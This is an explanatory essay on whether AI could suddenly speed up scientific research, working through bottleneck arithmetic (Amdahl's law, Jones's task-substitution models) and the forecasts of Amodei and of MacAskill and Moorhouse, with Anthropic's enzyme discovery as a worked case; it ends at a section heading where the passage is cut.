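# Can AI cause a sudden jump in the speed of scientific research?

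## What research speed is, and what would count as a step change

Scientific research turns open questions into knowledge that other people can rely on, such as a proved theorem, a working drug or a better battery. Research speed is how much progress people make toward such an outcome in a year. Researchers read what others have found, think of an explanation, plan a test, run it, interpret the data and persuade colleagues that the result is right. In the last few years, AI systems have taken on a growing share of the reading, planning and calculating. An AI research agent carries out several research steps in a row with little human direction, using tools such as databases and computer code. Agents now finish in hours some jobs that used to take a specialist weeks. But researchers still have to wait for cells to grow and for referees to review their papers. Whether research as a whole could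 suddenly speed up depends on what happens to these slower parts of the work, and on what we mean by "speed" and "suddenly".

### One enzyme project, stage by stage

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides a biomedical project into nine stages: synthesis of existing knowledge, hypothesis, experiment design, ethics approval and permits, the experiment itself, data analysis, interpretation, writing, and publication. Real projects return to earlier stages, for instance when a reviewer asks for another experiment. Eight senior researchers reported that projects they had led from conception to publication in a high-impact journal took 72 months on average. They said the longest stages were the experiment, publication and data analysis.

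Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) gives a recent example of how agents and people now divide the work in such a project. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, formed a biology group with its own laboratory in the spring of 2026. The group's biologists chose the question and asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked on the data for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. This layout resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic estimates that the same analysis would take an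 experienced scientist weeks to months.

Agents can also design proteins that do not exist in nature. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes sessions of 24 or 48 hours in which Claude designed small proteins to bind to given targets, a job that has taken specialists weeks or months per target. Claude received no scientific guidance after the opening prompt and ran specialist design programs that were already public. People granted network permissions, kept the computers running and ordered the finished designs.

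Two outside firms then made and tested those designs in the laboratory. Anthropic says this kind of validation still takes weeks. A team with a candidate enzyme has to order the DNA, put it into cells, wait for the cells to grow, purify the protein and measure what it does. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes a company statement that human scientists perform all of the laboratory work at Anthropic. Some projects also need ethics approval, which takes between 50 and 138 days on average in the literature that Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed. Test-tube work on a virus enzyme mostly doesn't need that approval, but developing a drug from the enzyme would.

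Analysis is again done on a computer. In a second test, Anthropic gave Claude the raw files from two instruments that chemists use to check what a compound is and how pure it is. Claude returned finished results in 23 and 19 minutes, and its purity figure of 96.4% agreed with the contract laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement. That comparison somewhat overstates Claude's advantage, because a chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour for such a sample, and the four days include a follow-up measurement made three days in. Much of the remaining time was spent waiting, because the chemists take molecules one at a time and other work comes up.

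Review is slow for the same reason. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spends only about six hours per round. Agents can already draft a manuscript and a usable critique of one, but journals still leave the decision to people. The new enzyme has not passed peer review, and its discoverers do not know what it does, so nobody can yet build a gene-editing tool on it. A sound result also has to reach the people who might use it. All eight surveyed researchers rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit on acceleration.

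A bottleneck is the stage that limits the speed of the whole project. Finding the candidate enzymes took 21 hours. Cutting that to two would save less than a day on a project that will take months, because the laboratory work is now the bottleneck. It is easy to overestimate how much of a project AI could speed up. The surveyed researchers spent 73% of their project time on "cognitive" tasks, but the survey counted every stage except the physical experiment as cognitive, including months of waiting for ethics boards and journals.

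### Latency, throughput and laboratories run by software

Suppose the team wants to improve its enzyme and has 960 variants to test. Each test takes five days from start to result, mostly because cells have to grow. This is the experiment's latency. A technician who tests 96 variants a week needs ten weeks to test them all, while a robot that tests all 960 in parallel needs five days. The robot greatly increases throughput, the number of experiments finished per unit of time, but leaves latency unchanged.

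How much this helps depends on whether each experiment needs the results of earlier ones. If the team can list all 960 variants in advance, it gets its answer in under a week. If finding the best variant takes ten rounds, each building on the results of the last, the project takes at least fifty days however many robots the team buys. The growing time is incompressible, meaning that no better tool can shorten it within the given method. Hebenstreit and colleagues note that the gains from laboratory robots come mainly from running tasks in parallel and around the clock, and much less from doing each task faster.

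In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a cycle in which the software uses its current model to select experiments, turns them into instructions for the machines, collects the measurements, updates the model and selects again. A laboratory that only automates pipetting is not self-driving. For the enzyme team, a self-driving laboratory would pick a batch of variants, build and test them, and use the results to pick a better batch. This can reduce the number of experiments as well as the labour in each. In one 2021 project listed in the review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, software optimised an enzyme test after trying only 7% of the possible combinations of conditions.

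The robots in that project were in a government laboratory, and the software controlling them belonged to a company that had connected to them remotely. A cloud laboratory offers this arrangement as a service. Customers order and operate its instruments through software and get data back, without needing a laboratory of their own. *AutoLabs* mentions Coscientist, a chemistry system built on the language model GPT-4, which sends commands directly to cloud laboratories. A cloud laboratory need not be self-driving, since a person may choose every experiment, and many self-driving laboratories serve only the group that built them. The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that people remain on call in either case.

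### From Adam and Eve to research agents

Attempts to automate discovery long predate today's language models. DENDRAL, a Stanford program begun in the 1960s, worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. By King's account, an AI system first controlled laboratory equipment directly in 1990. King's own group then built Adam, a "robot scientist" for yeast genetics. Adam held competing hypotheses in logical form, chose the experiments that would best tell them apart, ran the experiments with robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. The group described the design in 2004 and reported Adam's discoveries in 2009. Scientists later confirmed the discoveries by hand, according to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*.

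Eve, which followed in 2015, looked for drugs. It used machine learning to choose which compounds in a collection to test, whereas the usual method is to test them all. It found that a known anticancer compound might work against malaria. King traces self-driving laboratories to Eve and hypothesis-forming "AI scientists" to Adam.

Language models made such systems more general, but changed their basic plan less. Coscientist could read an instrument's manual and then operate the instrument. The AI Scientist, a system from 2024, went from idea to finished manuscript in machine-learning research, where the experiments are programs. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (September 2026) reported that Eve, now equipped with language models and automated reasoning, was running its own research cycles on yeast, the organism Adam had studied. King thinks the field is ahead of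 schedule for automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. He also acknowledges that no existing system has the breadth of a first-rate scientist, and that people still choose the domain, the instruments and the goals in advance. Adam had already automated the whole research cycle by 2009, in one narrow area of biology, so automating the cycle is not enough by itself to speed up science as a whole.

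### What "discontinuous" can mean

People use "discontinuous" for several patterns of growth that look very different on a chart. The figures below are invented for illustration and start from a research speed of 1 that has been growing 3% a year.

| Pattern | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues (3% a year) | 1.03 | 1.34 | 1.81 |
| One-off jump: speed doubles in a year, then 3% again | 2.00 | 2.61 | 3.51 |
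| Lasting rise in the growth rate, to 10% a year | 1.10 | 2.59 | 6.73 |
| Fast but continuous: growth rate climbs two points every year | 1.05 | 3.66 | 68 |

The one-off jump is the most dramatic of the changes in year one, but by year twenty it matters least. Continuous growth can become extremely fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI powerful enough for 50% economic growth to arrive before AI powerful enough for 100%, probably with years between them. This progression would be continuous, even though growth at either rate would be an upheaval by ordinary standards.

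A step change here means a rise in research speed, within a short time, that would have taken many years on the earlier trend. AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for such jumps in the history of technology, measures their size in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates how long the old trend would have taken to produce the progress made since the last data point, then subtracts the time that actually passed. If a measure stood at 600, had been rising by 2 a year, and reached 800 five years later, the 200 units of progress equal 100 years of the old trend, so the size of the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of more than ten years substantial and those of more than a hundred large. It knows of ten robust jumps of more than a hundred years, but it can't say how common they are because it looked for cases it suspected were jumps.

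For a trend that grows by a steady percentage, years of trend = ln(new speed ÷ old speed) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate). At 3% annual growth, a doubling equals ln 2 ÷ ln 1.03, or about 23 years of trend. If the doubling happens within one year, the jump counts as 22 years, because one year of growth was expected anyway. On the same trend, a rise of 39% in one year would pass the ten-year mark, and a twentyfold rise would pass the hundred-year mark.

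The answer depends heavily on the baseline. In a field that had been growing 10% a year, the same doubling equals only seven years of trend. Where speed has been falling, the old trend would never produce a doubling, so the measure can't be used. Drug development may be such a field, since drugs have become slower and more expensive to develop over time. The answer also depends on when we redraw the trend. AI Impacts accepts a new, faster trend after two surprising points in a row. Measured against the original 3%, the last row of the table is about 34 years ahead of schedule after a decade, but if we redraw the trend every year, it never jumps.

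Research speed is a rate, whereas AI Impacts mostly measured levels, such as the size of the largest ship. If batteries had been gaining 5 units of capacity a year and suddenly began to gain 10, research speed would have doubled, but a chart of battery capacity would show a steeper line rather than a jump.

### Speed towards what

These calculations are meaningful only once someone states which outcome is being measured. AI Impacts gives the example of the cotton gin, the machine that separates cotton fibre from seed. One could measure the cotton it cleans per minute in perfect conditions, the cotton each worker cleans per day, the cost of the product or the number of injuries. A new gin might greatly change one of these and barely affect another.

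The enzyme project has the same problem. Research speed rose enormously in those 21 hours if we count candidates examined, but so far it has not risen if we count enzymes with a known function. Even a count of discoveries can be disputed, because Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate in Copenhagen, told reporters that his unpublished work describes essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) adds that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. If he is right, the agents' search advanced the field less than the announcement implied.

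Fields also differ, chiefly in how fast researchers can check an answer. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, observes that a computer can often verify a proposed solution in mathematics at negligible cost, while a test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. An agent that produces a thousand ideas a day is therefore far more useful to a mathematician than to a biologist who can run only thirty experiments. Papers are a poor substitute for checked results in either field. King warns that a system can automate the production of academic papers without achieving scientific insight. Manyika (2026), who leads research at Google, concedes in *Introductory Notes* that some announced AI advances have been overstated or have worked only in simulation.

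People who agree on all of this still expect different outcomes. The step-change view is that research speed will multiply within a few years, once AI and robots take over the stages that now limit it. The gradual view is that speed will rise steadily as bottlenecks are removed one at a time, because AI can't hurry cells, patients or institutions. A third view is that AI may multiply papers and experiments without much speeding up the discovery of the cures, materials and explanations people want.

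## How bottlenecks set the size of the gain

These views differ mainly over how many stages AI and robots will take over, and how soon. How to calculate the overall speedup from faster stages is much less disputed, and the calculation rules out some popular claims. If thinking takes half of a project's time, an AI system that thinks a thousand times faster than a scientist can at most double the project's speed.

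### Amdahl's law and the order of improvements

The simplest version comes from computing. Gene Amdahl, a designer of mainframe computers, argued in 1967 that extra processors help only with the part of a program that can use them. The same reasoning applies to a research project. Let the project take one unit of time, and let a new tool speed up a share p of it by a factor s. That share now takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole project, S:

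S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

S can't exceed 1/(1 − p), because p/s can't fall below zero however large s becomes. A tool that affects 90% of a project's duration can therefore make the project at most ten times as fast.

Now take a 100-day project with 90 days of thinking (reading, planning, analysis) and 10 days of bench work. Suppose AI makes the thinking 100 times faster and robots make the bench work 25 times faster.

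| | Thinking (days) | Bench (days) | Total (days) | Speed-up of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1x |
| Robots only | 90 | 0.4 | 90.4 | 1.1x |
| AI only | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 9.2x |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 77x |

If the robots come first, they make the project 1.1 times as fast. If they come after the AI, they cut it from 10.9 days to 1.3, making it another 8.4 times as fast. The robots save 9.6 days either way, but that is about a tenth of the original project and almost nine-tenths of the one the AI has already shortened. With both in place, the project is 77 times as fast as it was originally, whichever came first.

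So a laboratory that buys robots today and sees little benefit has learned very little about what robots will be worth once analysis is nearly instant. This is the best arithmetical reason to take a sudden jump seriously. But a single step that cannot be sped up can remove most of this late gain. If five of the ten bench days are cell growth, which has a fixed duration, the project takes 6.1 days even with everything else at full speed. The speed-up then drops from 77x to 16x, and no further improvement in AI or robots could push it past 20x.

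### A three-year biomedical project

Hebenstreit and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to biomedicine, using 20 speed-ups from 16 publications that appeared in the five years up to March 2025. Most of the speed-ups fell into two clusters. The first was below 3x and included office tasks as well as research: 1.3x for consulting, 1.7x for professional writing, 2.2x for programming, and 1.7x for a robotic chemistry system that made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. The second was above 10x for physical tasks and above 50x for cognitive ones. For example, an agent took 5 minutes to compare gene activity between samples, which two specialist facilities reported takes them 10 to 12 hours.

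From these clusters they built two scenarios. In the first, which stands for current AI as it spreads through laboratories, thinking and bench work both become twice as fast. In the second, a future AI with advanced robotics makes thinking 100 times faster and bench work 25 times faster. They then estimated project length with an extension of Amdahl's law:

total research time = (compressible time ÷ speed-up) + incompressible time

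Their example is a 36-month project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work. Three of the physical months cannot be shortened. Each cell below gives the project's new length in months and its overall speed-up.

| | Bench unchanged | Bench 2x | Bench 25x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking unchanged | 36.0 (1x) | 31.5 (1.1x) | 27.4 (1.3x) |
| Thinking 2x | 24.0 (1.5x) | 19.5 (1.8x) | 15.4 (2.3x) |
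| Thinking 100x | 12.2 (2.9x) | 7.7 (4.7x) | 3.6 (10x) |

Faster thinking alone speeds up research about 3x, faster bench work alone 1.3x, and the two together 10x. The order matters again, because making bench work 25 times faster gives a 1.3x gain at the start but a 3.4x gain once thinking is fast. The total gain cannot exceed 12x, because three of the original 36 months cannot be shortened. At 10x, those three months make up 83% of the remaining time, so better AI or better robots would add very little.

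The inputs to this calculation are less reliable than the calculation itself. Many of the high values come from a single task under favourable conditions, and some compare a machine's measured time with a rough estimate of a person's. Others are gains in throughput. One robot ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, about 40x faster than the estimated half a day each by hand. Such a gain shortens a project's bench work only if the experiments can run in parallel. Projected gains are also much larger than those achieved. One protein-engineering project took six months, compared with the usual six to twelve, and its projected speedup of 15x to 50x is a best case that assumes continuous operation. One cloud laboratory claims, from its own data, to produce publishable measurements 90 times faster, but it estimates only a 2x reduction in time to publication.

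How the model treats waiting matters even more. Like the survey, it counts peer review and ethics approval as cognitive work, so the 100x speed-up applies to them too, and all 24 cognitive months shrink to about a week. If peer review alone still took 17 weeks, the project would take about seven and a half months, and the overall speed-up would be 4.8x instead of 10x.

The researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed doubted the assumed speed-ups, but more for some tasks than for others. They saw a summary of the published values before judging whether 100x and 25x were plausible for a project they had led. All seven who answered on experiment design called the figure an overestimate, as did seven of eight on running the experiments and seven of eight on generating hypotheses. More of them accepted the figure for paperwork. Four of seven found it plausible for ethics approval, four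 of eight for writing the manuscript and three of eight for publication. Most thought the need for people to set the research direction was a minor limit or none. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people requires a definite amount of time, and another had to look for an effect three months after the treatment.

Eight people can't settle what is plausible, and scientists may underrate tools they haven't used. But we can calculate how much smaller the gain would be if their doubts were right. If thinking became ten times faster rather than a hundred, the 36-month project would take 5.8 months, a sixfold speed-up. If instead bench work became only twice as fast, it would take 7.7 months. If both happened, it would take 9.9 months, a 3.6x speed-up. Finishing a project in under a third of the usual time would still be a remarkable change in biomedicine, but well short of 10x.

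The calculation could also be too pessimistic, because it assumes the methods and the number of experiments stay the same. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that simulation replaces experiments, or that AI chooses experiments so well that far fewer are needed.

### When the budget can move

Amdahl's law also takes the division of effort as given. A laboratory that suddenly gets its data analysis almost free would not carry on as before. It would spend the savings on technicians, instruments and more experiments. Economists handle this by describing research as a set of tasks that compete for one budget. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, starts from this equation:

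Ż = ζ · Z^φ · [ ∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj ]^(1/θ), with θ < 0

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z | The outcome people want to improve, such as survival with a heart disease |
| Ż | Progress in Z per unit of time, which is research speed |
| j | A label for each task, running from 0 to 1 |
| r(j) | How much of task j gets done |
| θ | The strength of bottlenecks: the further below zero, the stronger they are |
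| φ | Whether past progress makes further progress easier (above 0) or harder (below 0) |
| ζ | A constant that sets the scale |
| γ | The share of tasks that machines can do |
| m(j) and M | The productivity of machines at task j, and its average over all automated tasks |
| H | The productivity of people, which Jones takes to be the same at every task |
| μ and w | The cost of a unit of machinery, and the wage |

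The part in square brackets is an average of the outputs of all the tasks, and θ sets the kind of average. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and the output of one then grows without limit. An ordinary average would also grow without limit. With θ = −1, the average is a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the smallest values, and it only rises from 1 toward 2. Economists often express the same property as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1 means σ = 0.5. The lower σ is, the less extra output from one task makes up for a shortage of another.

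"Machines" here include telescopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory gives a task to a machine when the machine produces at least as much per dollar as a person does (m(j)/μ ≥ H/w). It then divides its budget among the tasks to maximize Ż.

Jones's first result, which covers small improvements, is that if machines become 1% more productive, research speed at first rises by 1% times the machines' share of research spending. This is because a 1% better machine saves 1% of the machine budget, and the laboratory can spend that saving on everything it does. In American and OECD statistics, wages are about two-thirds of research spending, which leaves at most one-third for machines. Machines that are 10% better would therefore make research at most about 3% faster. The actual gain would be smaller, because the non-wage third also pays for buildings and materials.

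Large improvements bring diminishing returns, because the better machines get at their tasks, the smaller their share of spending becomes. Let s stand from here on for a share of spending, rather than a speed-up as in Amdahl's law. If machine productivity rises by a factor λ, research speed rises by

η = [1 − s · (1 − λ^(σ−1))]^(−1/(1−σ))

With s = 1/3 and σ = 0.5, machines that are ten times better make research 1.7 times as fast, and a hundredfold improvement makes it 2.0 times as fast. Infinitely good machines would make it 2.25 times as fast. If AI can do only half of the tasks that machines now perform, infinitely good AI would make research 1.44 times as fast. Jones points out that gains of this size would still matter enormously over time. Raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, roughly a 1.44-fold increase, would make people 47 times as productive after 150 years rather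 than 15 times.

Research speeds up far more when machines take over new tasks than when they get better at the tasks they already do. With the same starting values, infinitely productive machines make research 4 times as fast if they also take over a quarter of the tasks people do now, 9 times as fast if they take over half, and 225 times as fast if they take over nine-tenths. Jones counts AI as "transformative" if it makes research at least ten times as fast. To reach that threshold, machines must take over about 53% of human research tasks, even if they are infinitely productive.

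Past that threshold, the improvement required of the machines falls quickly as they take over more tasks. If machines already do half of all research tasks and take over 60% of the rest, they must become about 116 times more productive to speed up research tenfold. If they take over 80% of the rest, an 11-fold improvement is enough. But if a machine costs as much as a person for the same output, automating every task leaves progress per dollar unchanged.

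These multiples describe the initial jump. If each advance makes the next one harder, as Jones says the evidence suggests for economic growth and computer chips, the long-run gain is smaller. Bottlenecks can also arise between fields, when slow progress in one limits the benefit of faster progress in another. A patient cured of cancer may still die of heart disease or develop dementia, so a tenfold acceleration in cancer research would not lengthen lives at ten times the old rate.

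### What infinite productivity would be worth

The limiting case of infinite productivity deserves a closer look because it gives a ceiling that depends on only two numbers, s and σ. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive it for the economy as a whole, as a warm-up for simulations of long-run growth. (This Jones is Charles, at Stanford.)

Tasks fall into two groups. AI will automate the first, which makes up a share s of total cost, and the second, which makes up the remaining 1 − s, stays as it is. In this kind of model, Y^((σ−1)/σ), where Y is total output, is the sum of two terms, one for each group. If markets are competitive, each term's share of that sum equals its group's share of total cost. The term for the tasks that stay as they are is therefore (1 − s) · Y^((σ−1)/σ).

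Now let the output of the automated group become infinite. Since σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, and an infinite quantity raised to a negative power is zero. The automated group's term disappears, which leaves

Y_new^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − s) · Y^((σ−1)/σ)

Solving for the ratio of new output to old gives

Y_new / Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This formula assumes that the inputs to all the other tasks stay put. Benjamin Jones's laboratory would behave differently, since the automated tasks no longer cost anything and the share s of the budget that paid for them is free. Spread over the remaining tasks, the money gives each of them 1/(1 − s) times as much as before. Total output rises by that extra factor, and the exponent grows by one:

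(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ) + 1) = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the two formulas give these gains:

| Cost share of the automated tasks | Other inputs stay put | A fixed budget moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.19x | 1.78x |
| 0.9 | 2.7x | 27x |
| 0.99 | 7.2x | 720x |

The first entry is the case Jones and Tonetti use for all cognitive work in the economy (they print 1.18, but the formula gives 1.19). In that case, perfectly automating tasks that now account for a third of all costs would make the economy only a fifth richer. The columns differ by a factor of 1/(1 − s), which is 1.5 in the first row, 10 in the second and 100 in the third. So whether laboratories can redeploy their money hardly matters when AI does a third of the work, but matters more than almost anything else when AI does nearly all of it.

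Which column applies depends on who is speeding up and how quickly. A single institute can shift its budget within a year or two, and it is too small to affect the price of technicians or microscopes. If a whole field tries to shift its budget at the same time, trained people and instruments will be scarce and get more expensive, so for some years the field's gain will be closer to the first column.

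The second column also measures progress per dollar, not the speed of one project. Waiting for cells to grow takes many days but costs little, so it is a tiny share of spending. The saved money would pay for more experiments but wouldn't make each one finish sooner. When each experiment depends on the last, Amdahl's law, applied to days rather than dollars, is therefore the better guide.

Amdahl's law is a special case of the second formula. If every project needs each task in fixed proportions, σ is zero, the exponent 1/(1 − σ) is 1, and the gain is 1/(1 − s), where s is now a share of time. A higher σ gives a larger gain because the laboratory can do more of a cheap task and less of an expensive one, for instance by running a million free calculations to avoid a few costly experiments.

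In both columns, most of the gain comes late. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that large gains in economic growth will come only after automation removes the vast majority of weak links, the essential tasks that hold back total output. He notes that people still decide which matrix to invert, even though computers already do the inversion almost instantly.

### Models in which the stages multiply

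Not all economists build bottlenecks into the formula in this way. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, write the productivity of a research team as a product of four stages:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here α measures how productive the team is at finding questions, and β measures how productive it is at finding ideas that might answer them. γ (unrelated to Jones's γ) is the chance that a design picked for testing will work, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can do per unit of time. Because ω is a product, doubling any factor doubles ω whatever the others are, and if δ goes to infinity, so does ω. This corresponds to σ = 1, where a stage at zero still makes the total zero, but no stage puts an upper limit on it.

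Some limits return because α and γ are probabilities and can't exceed 1. If one candidate drug in a hundred works today, better selection can raise γ at most a hundredfold. A team that already succeeds with one design in five can gain at most fivefold. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the team has enough scientists to run every test its ideas call for. Without this assumption, faster idea generation would soon create a backlog of tests.

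Unlike the other calculations, their model does account for how better thinking reduces the number of experiments a project needs. Suppose one candidate in a hundred works and each test takes five days. A team testing them one by one can expect to spend 500 days at the bench, on top of 100 days of reading and planning. An AI model that raises the success rate to one in ten cuts the expected bench time to 50 days, even though each test still takes five days. Hebenstreit and colleagues' calculation would not include this gain.

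But the project as a whole gets only four times faster, not ten times as the product formula implies, because the 100 days of planning remain and the total falls from 600 days to 150. The formula describes the search for a successful test reasonably well, since the expected search time is one divided by γ × δ, but a project's total time is the sum of the durations of its successive stages.

The model's inventors seem to accept this in their examples. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) presents the same product and then describes bottlenecks that move. In drug discovery, AI can screen billions of candidate molecules, and the bottleneck has shifted to clinical trials, which take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. In chip design, AI has cut circuit layout from months to hours, but choosing an architecture and manufacturing reliable chips still slow the process.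 In a strict product, a slow trial stage would lower the total without reducing the percentage gain from better molecules. Oettl's examples fit a model with σ below 1 much better, because in that model a slow stage does reduce the percentage gain.

Agrawal and colleagues also don't predict an explosion. They expect human judgment to remain necessary for the next decade or so, and they would call AI transformational even if it only doubled an economy's growth rate from 2% to 4%.

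### How strong are the bottlenecks in research?

The size of the gain now depends almost entirely on σ, and the evidence for its value in research is thin. The most direct estimate comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who fitted an equation like the one above to hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found that θ was below zero in every field and close to −1 in the median field, which means σ was about 0.5 there. However, the study relied on differences among researchers, so it measures how far a strong colleague makes up for a weak one. It did not test whether cheap computation makes up for scarce experiments to the same degree.

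Jones supports the estimate with historical examples. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as fast. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the naked eye by similarly vast margins. If a huge improvement in one task could make up for slow progress in the others, these tools should have sped up research enormously. The argument is persuasive against σ of 1 or more, but it can't distinguish a σ of 0.3 from one of 0.7. Problems may also have become harder over the same period, which would have hidden part of the tools' contribution.

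The figure of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use comes from studies of how easily firms across the economy replace workers with capital, not from studies of laboratories. One meta-analysis supports 0.3, while two recent papers find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits, because part of the replacement comes from automating new tasks, which their σ excludes. They add that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power multiplied. This is what one would expect if computing were a poor substitute for everything else, but it also concerns the whole economy.

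Benjamin Jones expects σ to differ between research fields and proposes measuring it by experiment. Researchers could, for example, use PaperBench, an AI test that breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. They could vary how well each task is done and measure the effect on the finished replication.

Until someone does this, the size of the eventual gain is very uncertain, and the uncertainty grows with the share of work that AI takes over. If infinitely productive AI takes over tasks that make up a third of research costs, and the money spent on them moves to the remaining tasks, research speeds up 1.8x with σ at 0.3, 2.25x at 0.5 and 3.9x at 0.7. If those tasks make up nine-tenths of costs, the speedups are 27x, 100x and about 2,150x.

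## The case for a step change

People who expect a step change can accept this arithmetic, because they expect AI to take over nearly every stage of research rather than a third of them.

### A century of biology in a decade

The best-known forecast is by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who predicts in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That would make research about ten times as fast. On the 3% trend used earlier, a tenfold rise would take 78 years, so it would count as a step change if it happened within five years.

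Amodei's timeline starts only when "powerful AI" exists, by which he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can operate alone for days or weeks, and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Millions of copies run at once. The model has no body, but it can control laboratory robots through a computer or tell people which experiments to run.

Amodei lists five things that would still limit such a model. Processes in cells, animals and people take a certain amount of time. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict. Laws and habits restrict what people may do or will accept. Finally, no model can break the laws of physics.

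His argument for a tenfold speed-up starts from major discoveries, which he estimates drive more than half of all progress in biology. The field produces about one a year by his count, often a tool such as genome sequencing or CRISPR. He thinks these discoveries depend mainly on talent, because the same few people often make several of them and many started as small projects that nobody thought promising. Some could have come much earlier. For example, biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Many of the discoveries are also independent of one another, so AI biologists could pursue them in parallel.

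This evidence has other explanations. For example, people who make one big discovery get better laboratories and students, which helps them make the next. If major discoveries drive half of progress, making only those ten times as frequent would speed up biology 5.5 times. Amodei estimates a tenfold speedup because he expects everything else in biology and medicine to follow from major discoveries, so his estimate also depends on development and trials speeding up.

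He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both are speed-ups of at least a hundredfold, so he objects to how soon the progress would start rather than how fast it would go. Researchers must repeat some experiments a minimum number of times, and each repetition takes time, but many results could arrive together after that wait. On a chart, this would look like a few years of little progress followed by a steep rise.

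Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats the definition of powerful AI. Amodei imagines 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027. He treats powerful AI as still to come, and says it could be one to two years away or considerably further.

### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similar number for technology as a whole. They argue that human research effort grows about 4% a year, while AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. That is because running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year, and the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. This growth adds little to the total while AI does a tiny share of the world's research. Once AI does as much research as people do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think fairly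 likely within a decade or two, total effort would grow far faster than it does now.

They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times today's research effort. Researchers increasingly duplicate one another's work, so in their model speed rises only with effort to the power of 0.75, and a tenfold speed-up takes 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5 times the effort. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so keeping up the faster pace takes 40% more effort every year, or 29 times as much after ten years. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives a little over 600.

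In one conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. The scenario does not depend on AI systems improving themselves.

Laboratories are the weak point of this calculation. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that extra thinking is worth less when experiments are scarce, and they allow for it with a product:

research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

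C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. If P stays fixed, C has to grow about 10,000-fold instead of 600-fold, and it still easily does so in their scenario. But in a product like this σ is 1, so enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. The most direct estimate for research puts σ near 0.5. At that value, with the same shares, even infinite thinking would raise research effort only 3.3-fold if equipment stayed fixed, or 11-fold if laboratories could put all the money they saved into experiments. In their model, research would then be 2.5 to 6 times as fast at first, and more thinking would not make it any faster.

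They also test a harsher version, in which progress increasingly has to wait for experiments that must be run one after another. Each tenfold rise in thinking then adds only a fixed amount of speed. The ten-million-fold rise still makes progress about 13 times as fast, but they concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially once discoveries also get harder.

They also reply that slow fields do not hold back fast ones. Mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still. That may be enough to speed up science on average, but it would not get new drugs to patients any sooner. Amodei's forecast is bolder because it concerns a field full of slow experiments.

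### What the founders of AI-run laboratories claim

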